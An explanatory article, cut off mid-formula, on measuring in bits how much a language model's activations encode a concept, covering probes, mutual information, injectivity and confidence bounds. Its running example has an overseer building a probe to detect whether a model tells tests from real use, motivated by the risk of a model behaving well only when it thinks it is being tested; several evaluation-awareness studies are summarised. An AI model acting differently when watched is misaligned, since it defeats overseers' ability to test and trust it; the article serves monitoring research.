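# Measuring how much a model internally represents a concept, and the limits of information estimates

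## Concepts, activations and bits

A language model is a neural network that continues text. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, which anyone with the model's files can record. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies these numbers, have long asked whether they encode recognisable properties of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. The amount they encode is usually measured in bits, a unit from Claude Shannon's information theory.

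The definitions are hard to apply because they refer to probabilities that are unknown for a real model and that researchers must estimate from a limited number of examples. A large number of bits about a property also does not by itself show that the model uses that information.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write what happens at each layer as a running sum:

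vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between positions in the text, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" a few tokens earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a smaller network that works on one position at a time. Both add to the vector, so the vector after layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers added. An activation here means this vector at one layer and one position. A text of 500 tokens yields 500 activations per layer, and anyone taking a measurement has to choose which ones to use.

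### Concepts as labels, and the probe

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that stays recognisable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no human name. To measure a concept, we need to define it more narrowly, as a property that a person can label on each text. The label of a text drawn at random from a collection is a random variable, Y, and the activation that the model computes for that text is another, A. Every statement about bits then describes how Y and A vary together over that collection. The result may differ for another collection, even with the same model and layer.

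The standard instrument is the probe, a separate predictor that guesses the label from the activation. Researchers run the model on labelled texts, save the activations, and train the probe on them while the model itself stays frozen. Then they check the probe on texts that it did not train on. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

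q(yes | a) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Other probes add one or more nonlinear layers between the activation and the output, which lets them detect patterns that no weighted sum can.

Barez and colleagues place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. By the time Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers*, it was a prominent tool in the field, and critics had already found several methodological faults in it.

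### An invented example

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish tests from real use. A model could use this distinction to behave well only when the text looks like a test, which would be a serious problem. The overseer, model and data are invented, and this example continues throughout.

The overseer picks one layer, where each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and records the activation at the last token of each of 3,200 labelled texts. Half the texts come from tests and half from real use. The overseer trains probes on 1,600 texts, uses 800 for development (comparing probes and choosing their settings), and keeps the remaining 800 for a final test. Each of these three sets is also half tests and half real use.

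Researchers have asked much the same question about real models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes at all 80 layers of one model from six datasets, 480 in total. The standard method was to subtract the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts, though for one dataset the researchers also built probes from the difference between correct and incorrect answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extended the search to 35 models and found that the strongest linear probe was at a median depth of 46% of the way through the layers.

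Token position can matter as much as layer. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on the last token of the prompt did best at middle to late layers in five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, these probes separated tests from deployment only in the first few layers and performed near chance after that, so the paper also reports results from averaging the probe's score over all the prompt's tokens. An overseer who probed only the last token at a middle layer of that model might have concluded too quickly that it did not represent the distinction.

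The label describes where the text came from rather than what the model takes the text to be, which seems to be harder to measure. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) concerns awareness that a model does not put into words, and its probes were tested on how well they predicted a marker that the model emits. The best of ten probes, applied at a position just before the model's reasoning, reached a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) Four directions built from contrasting prompts had medians of only 0.45 to 0.56.

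### Uncertainty in bits

Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university notes, starts from a single event. Learning that something of probability p has happened conveys log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin landing heads conveys 1 bit, a one-in-eight event 3 bits, a certainty nothing. Entropy is the average of this over all the values that the label can take:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about the label before anyone observes anything. The overseer's even split gives 1 bit, the highest value possible for a yes-or-no label. A 90-to-10 split gives 0.469 bits, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.081 bits. A label with k possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ k bits.

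Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the activation is known:

H(Y | A) = average over a of Σ p(y | a) log₂(1/p(y | a))

A single activation can leave an observer less sure than before. If tests make up 1% of the texts and an activation raises the chance of a test to one half, uncertainty rises from 0.081 bits to 1 bit. Scarlett points out that this can happen for single observations but never on average.

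The difference between the two is mutual information:

I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that an unlimited reader would lose by seeing the activation. Suppose the activation were a single warning light instead of 4,096 numbers, and the light agreed with the overseer's label on 90% of texts and erred equally often in both directions. The remaining uncertainty would be 0.469 bits, so the light would carry 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. It also cannot exceed the entropy of the label, which is 1 bit for the overseer, so any estimate above 1 bit is wrong.

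Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that estimating this quantity is what probing should aim at. To connect it with an actual probe takes two further definitions, both of which compare a true distribution P with a predicted one Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/Q(y))

and gives the average number of extra bits that it costs to rely on Q when P is the truth. It is zero only if the two agree. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Mutual information is itself a divergence of this kind, between the joint distribution of Y and A and the distribution that they would have if they were independent.

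Cross-entropy is the average surprise of someone who predicts with Q while events follow P:

CE(P, Q) = Σ P(y) log₂(1/Q(y)) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

Suppose 80% of the texts with a certain kind of activation are tests. A probe that gives "test" a probability of 0.8 has an average log loss of 0.722 bits per text, which is the entropy and the lowest average possible. A probe that gives it 0.99 averages 1.340 bits, and the extra 0.618 bits are the divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. The second probe does worse than one that always gives 0.5, which has a loss of 1 bit, even though it correctly rates "test" as the more likely label.

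When a probe predicts labels from activations, the same sum holds on average over all activations. The probe's expected cross-entropy equals H(Y | A) plus the expected divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Nobody can observe these two parts separately, which causes much of the difficulty in estimating information.

All these quantities are in nats if they are calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2, and 1 nat is 1.443 bits. Machine-learning software usually reports losses in nats, so a probe that has learned nothing about an evenly split yes-or-no label has a loss of about 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

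### Processing cannot add information

One theorem constrains everything that follows. Suppose that B is computed from A, perhaps with some added randomness, and depends on the label in no other way. Then

I(Y; B) ≤ I(Y; A)

This is the data-processing inequality, which Scarlett proves in a few steps. Someone who sees both A and B is, on average, at least as certain about Y as someone who sees only B, so H(Y | B) ≥ H(Y | A, B). But B adds no information about Y once A is known, so H(Y | A, B) = H(Y | A). Therefore H(Y | B) ≥ H(Y | A), and subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives I(B; Y) ≤ I(A; Y).

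A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot carry more bits about the label than the text does. Likewise, a layer's activations, taken together across all positions, cannot carry more bits about the label than those of an earlier layer. But the activation at a single position, such as the last token, may well gain bits in later layers, because attention can bring in information from elsewhere in the text.

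The inequality also applies to a probe's output, which is a function of the activation, so no probe, however complex, can provide more information about the label than the activation contains. A probe can still fit chance patterns in its training texts, which is one reason to score it on different texts.

### What accuracy leaves out

Probing studies often report accuracy, the share of labels that the probe predicts correctly. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it is a poor measure of information on its own.

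The best-known problem with accuracy is that it depends on the base rate. If 90% of the texts in a collection come from real use, a probe that always outputs "real use" is 90% accurate but carries 0 bits of information about whether a text comes from real use. The warning light above was also 90% accurate, but on evenly split texts, and it carried 0.531 bits.

Accuracy also ignores confidence. Suppose two probes are both right on 80% of the overseer's texts. The first gives every answer a probability of 0.8, which is well calibrated, and removes 0.278 bits of uncertainty per text on average. The second is certain and right on 60% of the texts and does no better than a coin flip on the other 40%, so it removes 0.6 bits on average. The overseer should much prefer the second probe, because its probabilities also show which answers to rely on.

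Bits also allow comparison between concepts on one scale. Being right half the time about an evenly split yes-or-no label is chance, or 0 bits, while being right half the time about which of ten equally common topics a text belongs to gives 0.737 bits if the errors are spread evenly over the other nine. The maximums still differ (1 bit for the yes-or-no label and 3.32 for the topics), so it often helps to give the fraction of the entropy too, which is 22% for the topics.

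AUC avoids the base-rate problem, but it depends only on how the probe ranks the texts. A probe that scores every test 0.51 and every other text 0.49 gets the same perfect AUC as one with scores of 0.99 and 0.01.

Four measures build on these definitions. Held-out loss is a probe's average cross-entropy, in bits per label, on examples that it did not train on. Mutual information is defined for a reader with no limits, so researchers can only estimate or bound it for a real layer. V-information is the number of bits of uncertainty about the concept that a reader can remove when restricted to a given predictive family, such as all linear probes. Codelength is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits spent on learning the probe. All four concern decodability, which means that some probe can predict the concept from the activations,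 whereas use means that the model's output changes when someone alters or removes that information.

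## Deciding what to measure: presence, ease of extraction or use

Mutual information is the number of bits that the activations hold about the label "test or real use". It is an attractive target for the overseer because it doesn't depend on any particular probe. Its drawback is that, for an ordinary transformer, it almost always equals the number of bits that the text itself holds about the label. Pimentel and colleagues proved this in the same 2020 paper that proposed mutual information as the target.

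### Why text and activations hold the same number of bits

The argument needs one assumption, which is that different texts always produce different activations. Mathematicians call such a function injective. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The model computes the activations from the text, so the data-processing inequality gives I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; text).
2. No two texts share an activation, so some function takes each activation back to its text. It may be a lookup table too large for anyone to build, but it exists.
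3. Applying that function is also processing, so the same inequality gives I(Y; text) ≤ I(Y; A).

The two quantities are therefore equal. The proof holds for any label, such as a part of speech or whether the number of letters in the text is prime. Pimentel and colleagues, writing about the 2018 language model BERT, concluded that on this definition the search for syntax in its activations was "nonsensical". They argued that researchers would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the activations.

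Suppose that 10% of the overseer's texts are short greetings that appear equally often in tests and in real use, and that a reader who knows enough could identify the origin of every other text. The texts then leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the label on average, so they contain 0.9 bits of information about it. If the assumption holds, the last-token activation after every layer also contains 0.9 bits. A graph of mutual information by layer would be a flat line at 0.9 for this model and any other.

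### Do different texts get different activations?

Pimentel and colleagues called their assumption mild because there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same vector. This argument is plausible but isn't a proof, because a model doesn't assign vectors at random, and some of its operations, such as rescaling a vector to a standard size, discard information.

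*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer gives two different prompts different last-token activations with probability one. In this standard design, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The paper shows how to construct weights that give the two prompts different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore fall in the zero set with probability zero. Gradient descent changes the distribution of weights but cannot move any probability onto that set, so the probability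 is still zero after any finite number of training steps.

The theorem assumes smooth components, a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. It is easy to deliberately build a model for which it fails, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same starting vector, but ordinary training should not produce such a model.

The same researchers also looked for collisions in six models. They compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found none. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance was below one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations. By their count, this gave over 343 billion pairs per model, and again they found no collisions.

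A prompt is easy to recover from a layer's activations at every position, although the existence of an inverse function doesn't guarantee that it is easy to find. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, tries tokens until one reproduces that activation, then fixes that token and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

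Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried the same task on GPT-2, using a search that adjusts a continuous vector and selects a token only at the end. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, or 97.5% with a longer and wider search that took 27.5 seconds per token. The search failed mostly on common function words, whose vectors lie in crowded regions. In their comparison, SIPIT recovered all the prompts at 0.65 seconds per token.

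Recovering a text from its last activation alone is much harder. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoder networks to do this. For three pretrained models, the decoders recovered 35% to 40% of the tokens in 16-token texts, but only 5% to 6% in 512-token texts. For a small transformer that Badger had trained to predict the next token, 5.01% of the tokens in the longer texts were recovered, compared with 4.67% for the same network without training.

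The last activation identifies the entire text according to the theorem, but retains very little of it according to Badger's measurements. Both can be true because Badger counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computation. The paper sets that limit at about 96 hours on one 2017-era graphics processor, whereas mutual information is defined without any limit on computation.

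### How an untrained network "contains" the truth

Suppose a researcher collects thousands of fixed factual statements, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and half of them are true. The text of each statement determines whether it is true, so the text holds 1 bit of information about the label, which is the maximum. The injectivity theorem covers random weights before any training, so the activations of an untrained transformer also hold 1 bit about truth.

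This network has learned no facts. The knowledge comes from the unlimited reader, who by definition knows the correct probability of every label given every activation. A random serial number for each statement would also carry 1 bit about its label, so a measurement of 1 bit can't distinguish a model that knows geography from one that knows nothing.

Something similar happens with real readers that are strong enough. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied methods in which a second language model reads a target model's activations and answers questions about them. On a standard set of factual questions, the better of two methods was right 64% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. The same model was also right 64% of the time when given only the text. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did better, at 68% against 61%.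 When the researchers reconstructed the text from the activations and answered from the reconstruction, they matched the better method on most question types.

Li and colleagues then trained target models on facts about invented people, so that the answers were in the target's weights but not in the question or the reader's training. With wholly invented names and attributes, both methods scored zero. In the reverse case, where the reader had learned about the invented people and the target had not, the methods still scored between 12% and 50%, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses may account for some of this, as there were probably few possible answers per attribute, but they are unlikely to explain the higher scores. A score can therefore easily reflect the reader's knowledge rather than the target's.

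### Limits of the argument

Pimentel and colleagues set finite precision aside in a footnote, but real activations are made of rounded numbers. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token. There are therefore more arbitrary sequences of over about 3,900 tokens than possible activations, so some sequences must share the same activation.

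Repetitive texts come close to colliding far sooner. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, gave Gemma 7B two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other. At around 50 digits, the final activations differed by little more than the rounding error. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded stored activations more coarsely and found no collisions at 8 bits per number, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

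These collisions do little to make mutual information a useful measure, because a collision loses information about a concept only if the colliding texts have different labels. Suppose 1% of the overseer's texts were in colliding pairs, each with one test and one equally common text from real use. The activations would then hold at most 0.01 bits less information about the label than the texts do.

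Pooling can lose more information. Researchers often average the activations over all positions, and an average of the starting vectors, before any attention, may be identical for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". After a few layers the vectors also reflect word order. The average is still a smooth function of the weights, so the theorem's argument should carry over as long as some setting of the weights separates each pair of texts. A single position in the middle of a text differs because its activation contains no information about later words beyond what the earlier ones imply.

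Adding noise changes the estimate most. Suppose one number in the activation is 0 for tests and 1 for real use. Without noise, it holds 1 bit. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, it holds about 0.49 bits, and with a standard deviation of 5, about 0.007 bits. Mutual information now depends on how far apart the model places the two classes, which is closer to what most people want to know. In a related result, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still recovers the text if the disturbance at each position is smaller than half the gap between the closest candidates. But a model normally adds no noise to its activations apart from rounding, so whoever adds the noise chooses its size, and that choice largely determines the estimate.

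The text does not always settle whether a concept applies. Nobody can tell from the text "hello", or from the activations it produces, whether a tester typed it. In such cases the activations still carry as much information about the concept as the text does, but both carry less than they would if the text settled it. This equality also holds for facts about the model itself, such as whether its most likely answer is correct, because with fixed weights the text determines these too.

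Activations can hold more information about a concept than the text being compared when they also depend on something else. For example, an overseer might pool activations from two differently trained copies of a model and ask which copy produced each one. The activations may hold the full bit about this even though the texts hold 0 bits. The same can happen if the model has received an image or hidden instructions that the comparison leaves out.

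### Keeping the target or changing it

Pimentel and colleagues kept mutual information as the target and advised researchers to use the strongest probe they can find. A better probe gives a more accurate estimate because its expected loss is closer to the true remaining uncertainty. Many researchers had preferred simple probes because they feared a complex one would learn the task instead of revealing what the activations encode. Pimentel and colleagues called this distinction a false dichotomy, since learning the task and revealing what is encoded are the same in terms of information.

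There are good reasons for their position. Mutual information does not depend on which probe the researcher chooses, whereas any limit on the probe needs a justification. Limiting the number of layers is a poor choice because a network with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough. A weak probe can also make information seem absent when it is only hard to extract. An overseer who wants to be sure that activations sent to an outside company reveal nothing about users should try the strongest probe available, since an attacker would do the same.

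The other response is that the question was always about ease of extraction, or about whether the model uses the information. Later layers have a fixed amount of computation, so they can benefit when earlier layers put a concept in a convenient form. *Before the Choice* (2026), which deals with how models represent what lies ahead, aims to find out how information already in the input "becomes represented, organized, and potentially used". Its framework therefore requires baselines that try to reconstruct the result from the input.

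Pimentel and colleagues partly agreed. They accepted that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, but said that ease of extraction was hard to define and urged the field to pursue it.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) traced the odd results to the assumption that the reader already knows the true probabilities. They replaced this reader with one who starts from a prior belief and learns from a limited number of labelled examples. For such a reader, processing can add usable information, and seeing the activations can do harm. With very few examples, the reader did worse with BERT's large vectors than without them, because it overfitted. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also objects that Shannon's theory assumes observers with unlimited computation, and proposes a measure of what a limited observer can learn from data.

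The main objection to measuring ease of extraction is that the result depends on the probe and the amount of training data, and no single choice is correct. A network with one hidden layer may easily extract a concept that a linear probe misses entirely, and a probe that does well with 10,000 labelled texts may fail with 100. Two researchers can report different numbers for the same layer and both be right, so a number means little unless they also state the type of probe and the amount of data.

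The previous section's formula for a probe's expected loss covers both positions. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Zhu and Rudzicz connected them in 2020 by splitting H(Y | A) into H(Y) − I(Y; A):

expected loss of the probe = H(Y) − I(Y; A) + average divergence of the probe from the true probabilities

Researchers who follow Pimentel and colleagues try to shrink the last term, while those who care about ease of extraction want to know how large it is for a given reader. For two layers of the same model on the same texts, H(Y) is the same, and so is I(Y; A) if both layers represent each text differently. Any difference in expected loss must then come from the last term. A researcher who tries to estimate mutual information and reports that layer 20 "has more information" than layer 5 has therefore measured ease of extraction. This seems a strong reason to treat ease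 of extraction as the real subject of most probing studies, even if mutual information remains the right ceiling.

We need an intervention to find out whether the model uses a concept, because measuring the concept's presence or ease of extraction doesn't settle this. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) also points out that a high decoding score doesn't show how much the information shapes the activations.

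But interventions also have the problem of the unlimited reader. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements an algorithm by matching parts of the algorithm to parts of the network's activations and intervening on both. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complex. A claim about use therefore also needs a limit on how complex the link between concept and activations can be.

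### A quantity for each question

The overseer should settle on a question before choosing a probe.

| The overseer's question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Could any reader, however powerful, tell tests from real use? | Mutual information. For one fixed model it is nearly the same for the text, so a strong classifier on the text is a sensible first estimate. |
| Can a monitor built on a linear probe tell them apart? | V-information for linear probes, estimated from held-out loss |
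| How much work does it take to learn the distinction from labelled texts? | Codelength |
| Did training make the distinction easier to read? | V-information or codelength, compared with an untrained copy of the model |
| Does the model behave differently because of it? | The change in output when someone alters or removes the information |

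## Estimating the bits from a probe's loss or a Gaussian model

Suppose the overseer has trained a linear probe and its held-out loss is 0.35 bits per text. Without the activation, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit, so the probe removes 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 bits on average. The probe's only input is the activation, so the activations contain at least 0.65 bits of information about whether a text is a test.

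Researchers can also model the distribution of the activations, usually with Gaussians (bell curves in many dimensions), and calculate the information from a formula. This is quick but can produce impossible results, such as 1.66 bits about a yes-or-no label, which can carry at most 1 bit.

### A lower bound from the loss

Recall that a probe's expected loss is H(Y | A) plus its average divergence from the true probabilities. The divergence is never negative, so subtracting the loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound:

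I(Y; A) ≥ H(Y) − expected loss of the probe

Pimentel and colleagues based their estimates on this bound. The gap between its two sides equals the average divergence. If the overseer's activations really hold 0.9 bits, as in the greetings example, the gap is 0.25 bits, but the overseer can't measure it.

The bound holds for any distribution of activations and any probe that turns the 4,096 numbers into a probability. But it is only a lower bound, so a high loss doesn't show that the activations lack the information. A probe with a loss of 1 bit shows only that they hold at least 0 bits, which is always true.

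The difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the difference between the true values. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT's activations hold about parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared this with a simple lookup of each word's own vector. They assumed that every activation is unique, which implies that the activations hold at least as much information as the lookup. But the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the languages, so in at least some of the others it must have fallen further below the true value than the estimate for the lookup did.

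The bound also needs the entropy of the label. The overseer fixed this at 1 bit by collecting equal numbers of texts from tests and real use. If the overseer had instead drawn a random sample of 800 texts, about 10% of them from tests, they would have had to estimate the entropy from the label frequencies, with a standard error of about 0.03 bits. This is rarely a serious problem for a label with few values, but it is much worse for a variable such as a whole article, where researchers may have to estimate both entropies from the losses of fitted models. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) points out that the difference between the two estimates is then neither an upper nor a lower bound.

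### From labelled texts to a held-out loss

The texts usually come in groups, such as the items of one benchmark or the chat logs of one company. Suppose that the overseer's 3,200 texts come from 40 such sources, with 80 texts each. The procedure is then:

1. Split by source. Put 20 sources in the training set, 10 in the development set and 10 in the final test set, with equal numbers of test and real-use sources in each.
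2. Train the probe on the training set with a penalty on large weights, and choose the size of the penalty on the development set.
3. Calibrate the probe's probabilities on the development set.
4. Fix everything, including any limits on the probabilities, and calculate the loss on the final test set once.
5. Subtract the loss from the entropy of the label, and report the result with an interval.

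If the overseer split the texts at random instead, each source would probably appear in all three sets. The probe could then learn to recognise the layout of a particular benchmark and do well on the final set without learning anything about tests in general. It would still provide 0.65 bits on texts from those 40 sources, but might provide little on texts from a new one.

The penalty matters because there are more weights than training texts. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate 1,600 activations perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty or early stopping, training would keep increasing the weights to push the training loss toward zero, and the probe's predicted probabilities would end up far too close to 0 or 1.

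An overconfident probe would give the overseer a much weaker bound. If a probe is right on 90% of texts, its loss implies at least 0.531 bits when it always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, but only 0.002 bits when it always gives 0.999.

The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the probe's total by a constant T before turning it into a probability:

q(test | a) = σ((w · a + b) / T)

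Here T = 3.1 turns 0.999 into 0.9. The answers stay the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Only T has to be fitted, so 800 development texts are usually plenty, but if they come from only ten sources, T may suit other sources less well.

### How much of the result could be luck

The bound concerns the expected loss over all texts of this kind, whereas the overseer has an average over 800. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the two can differ, provided that the losses are independent and have a fixed range. To ensure the latter, the overseer replaces any probability below 0.01 with 0.01 and any above 0.99 with 0.99. The loss on a single text then lies between 0.014 and 6.644 bits, a range R of 6.63 bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss is no higher than the observed average plus

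R √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

where N is the number of test texts. With N = 800 and δ = 0.05, this is 6.63 × 0.0433 = 0.29 bits. The overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the activations hold at least 0.65 − 0.29 = 0.36 bits. McAllester and Stratos give a version that limits the error in both directions, for which the margin is 0.32 bits.

A margin of 0.29 bits is large for a 1-bit label. Halving it would take four times as many texts, and reducing it to 0.05 bits would take about 26,000 texts. Tightening the limits on the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95 reduces the margin to 0.18 bits, but every confident correct answer then has a loss of at least 0.074 bits instead of 0.014.

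Hoeffding's inequality gives such a conservative limit because it has to hold even for the worst distribution, in which half the losses are at each end of the range. Real losses are mostly small. A bootstrap uses the spread of the observed losses instead. The overseer draws 800 losses at random from the 800 observed, with replacement, takes their average, and repeats this several thousand times. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, 95% of these averages will be less than about 0.05 bits above the original average, which gives a lower limit of 0.60 bits.

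| Method | Margin (bits) | Lower limit (bits) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.29 | 0.36 | Independent texts, fixed range |
| Empirical Bernstein, which also uses the observed variance | 0.15 | 0.50 | Independent texts, fixed range |
| Bootstrap over texts | 0.05 | 0.60 | Independent texts, and a sample large enough to show the rare large losses |
| Bootstrap over sources | 0.10 | 0.55 | Independent sources, and enough of them |

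The last row is usually the most relevant, because texts from the same source tend to be easy or hard together. The overseer redraws whole sources instead of single texts. The figure of 0.10 assumes a correlation of only 0.05 between the losses of two texts from the same source, and even this doubles the margin. Ten sources are very few for a bootstrap, so the true uncertainty may well be greater. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to ten independent source averages, gives a margin of 2.6 bits, which is too wide to be useful because it exceeds the label's entropy.

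None of these intervals accounts for choosing the best of many probes on the final test set. If the overseer tested one probe at each of 80 layers and reported the best, a valid Hoeffding margin would have to cover all 80 at once, which would widen it from 0.29 to 0.45 bits. This is a good reason to choose the layer on the development set.

### Turning accuracy into bits

Many papers report only a probe's accuracy. Fano's inequality converts this into a bound on information. If a guess based on the activation is wrong with probability e and the label has k possible values, then

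H(Y | A) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(k − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. *Quantum information theory* gives a short proof, which is easiest to follow as a message. Suppose someone has the activation, and therefore the guess, and wants to know the label. We first tell them whether the guess is wrong, which takes at most h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, we tell them which of the other k − 1 values is correct, which takes at most log₂(k − 1) bits. The remaining uncertainty can't be greater than the cost of removing it.

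For a yes-or-no label, the second term is zero. If the overseer's probe is right on 90% of texts, the activations hold at least 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits. For ten equally common topics and an accuracy of 50%, the bound is 3.322 − 2.585 = 0.737 bits. This is the figure given earlier for errors spread evenly over the other nine topics, which is the worst case. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) writes the right-hand side as the exact maximum of the conditional entropy, so the error rate alone cannot give a better general bound.

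The loss gives 0.65 bits rather than 0.531 because the probe's confidence varies between texts. *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (2021) proves that, for an evenly split yes-or-no label, the information in a classifier's output is the average of 1 − h(c), where c is the probability that an answer is right given its confidence. At 90% accuracy, this average is lowest, at 0.531 bits, if every answer has the same confidence. It is highest, at 0.8 bits, if the classifier is certain and right on 80% of texts and guesses on the rest. The activations may hold more than 0.8 bits, since another probe could do better.

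Fano's inequality can nevertheless give the stronger guarantee when data are limited. Each prediction is scored as 0 or 1, so a few confident mistakes can't dominate the average as they can with the loss. If a probe makes 80 errors on 800 independent texts, an exact binomial interval shows with 95% confidence that its true error rate is at most about 12%. Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.36 from the loss and Hoeffding's inequality. An overseer using whichever bound is higher should calculate each at 97.5% confidence, to keep the chance that either is wrong to at most 5%.

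The inequality also turns an upper bound on the information into an upper bound on accuracy. If the activations held at most 0.1 bits about the label, no reader could be right on more than about 68% of texts. A probe can't establish an upper bound on the information, though, because its loss and accuracy give only lower bounds.

### One Gaussian per class

A probe need not learn its weights by trial and error. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) modelled the activations for each value of the label as a Gaussian, then used Bayes' rule to turn this into a prediction:

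q(y | a) = π(y) N(a; μ_y, Σ_y) / [sum of the same product over all label values]

Here N is the Gaussian density, π(y) is the share of texts with label y, and μ_y is the average of their activations. The covariance matrix Σ_y records how much each number in those activations varies and how each pair varies together. Statisticians call this quadratic discriminant analysis.

Suppose an activation is a single number that averages +1 for tests and −1 for real use, with a variance of 1 in both. At 0.5, the test density is e (about 2.7) times the real-use density. If tests and real use are equally common, the probability that an activation of 0.5 came from a test is 2.7/3.7, or 0.73.

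If both classes have the same covariance matrix, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so the probe is linear. If the matrices differ, the boundary between the classes can be a curve. Suppose one number in the activation is close to 0 for real use but equally often close to +10 and −10 for tests. No linear probe on this number could do well, but a Gaussian probe can, because the two classes have very different variances.

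Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose Gaussians to find out which numbers in a vector hold information about grammar, such as tense or case. To leave a number out of a Gaussian, we just delete its entry in the average and its row and column in the covariance matrix, so one fit gives a probe for every subset of numbers. They estimate that choosing the best 50 of BERT's 768 numbers one at a time would otherwise require training about 38,400 neural networks. Across 36 languages, they found that about 35 of BERT's numbers were enough to capture most of its information about a grammatical property. For fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, about 10 were enough.

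Subtracting the probe's held-out loss from the entropy of the label gives an estimate of the information. This estimate is a lower bound for any probe, even if the activations are nothing like Gaussian, because a poor model only increases the loss and so lowers the estimate.

### More dimensions than texts

The hard part is estimating the covariance matrix. For activations of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but the overseer has only 800 training texts per class. These 800 activations vary in at most 799 directions around their average, so the estimated variance is zero in the other 3,297. The estimated matrix then has a determinant of zero and no inverse, which leaves the Gaussian density undefined.

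Having more texts than dimensions doesn't fully solve the problem. The entropy of a Gaussian in d dimensions is

½ log₂((2πe)^d det Σ)

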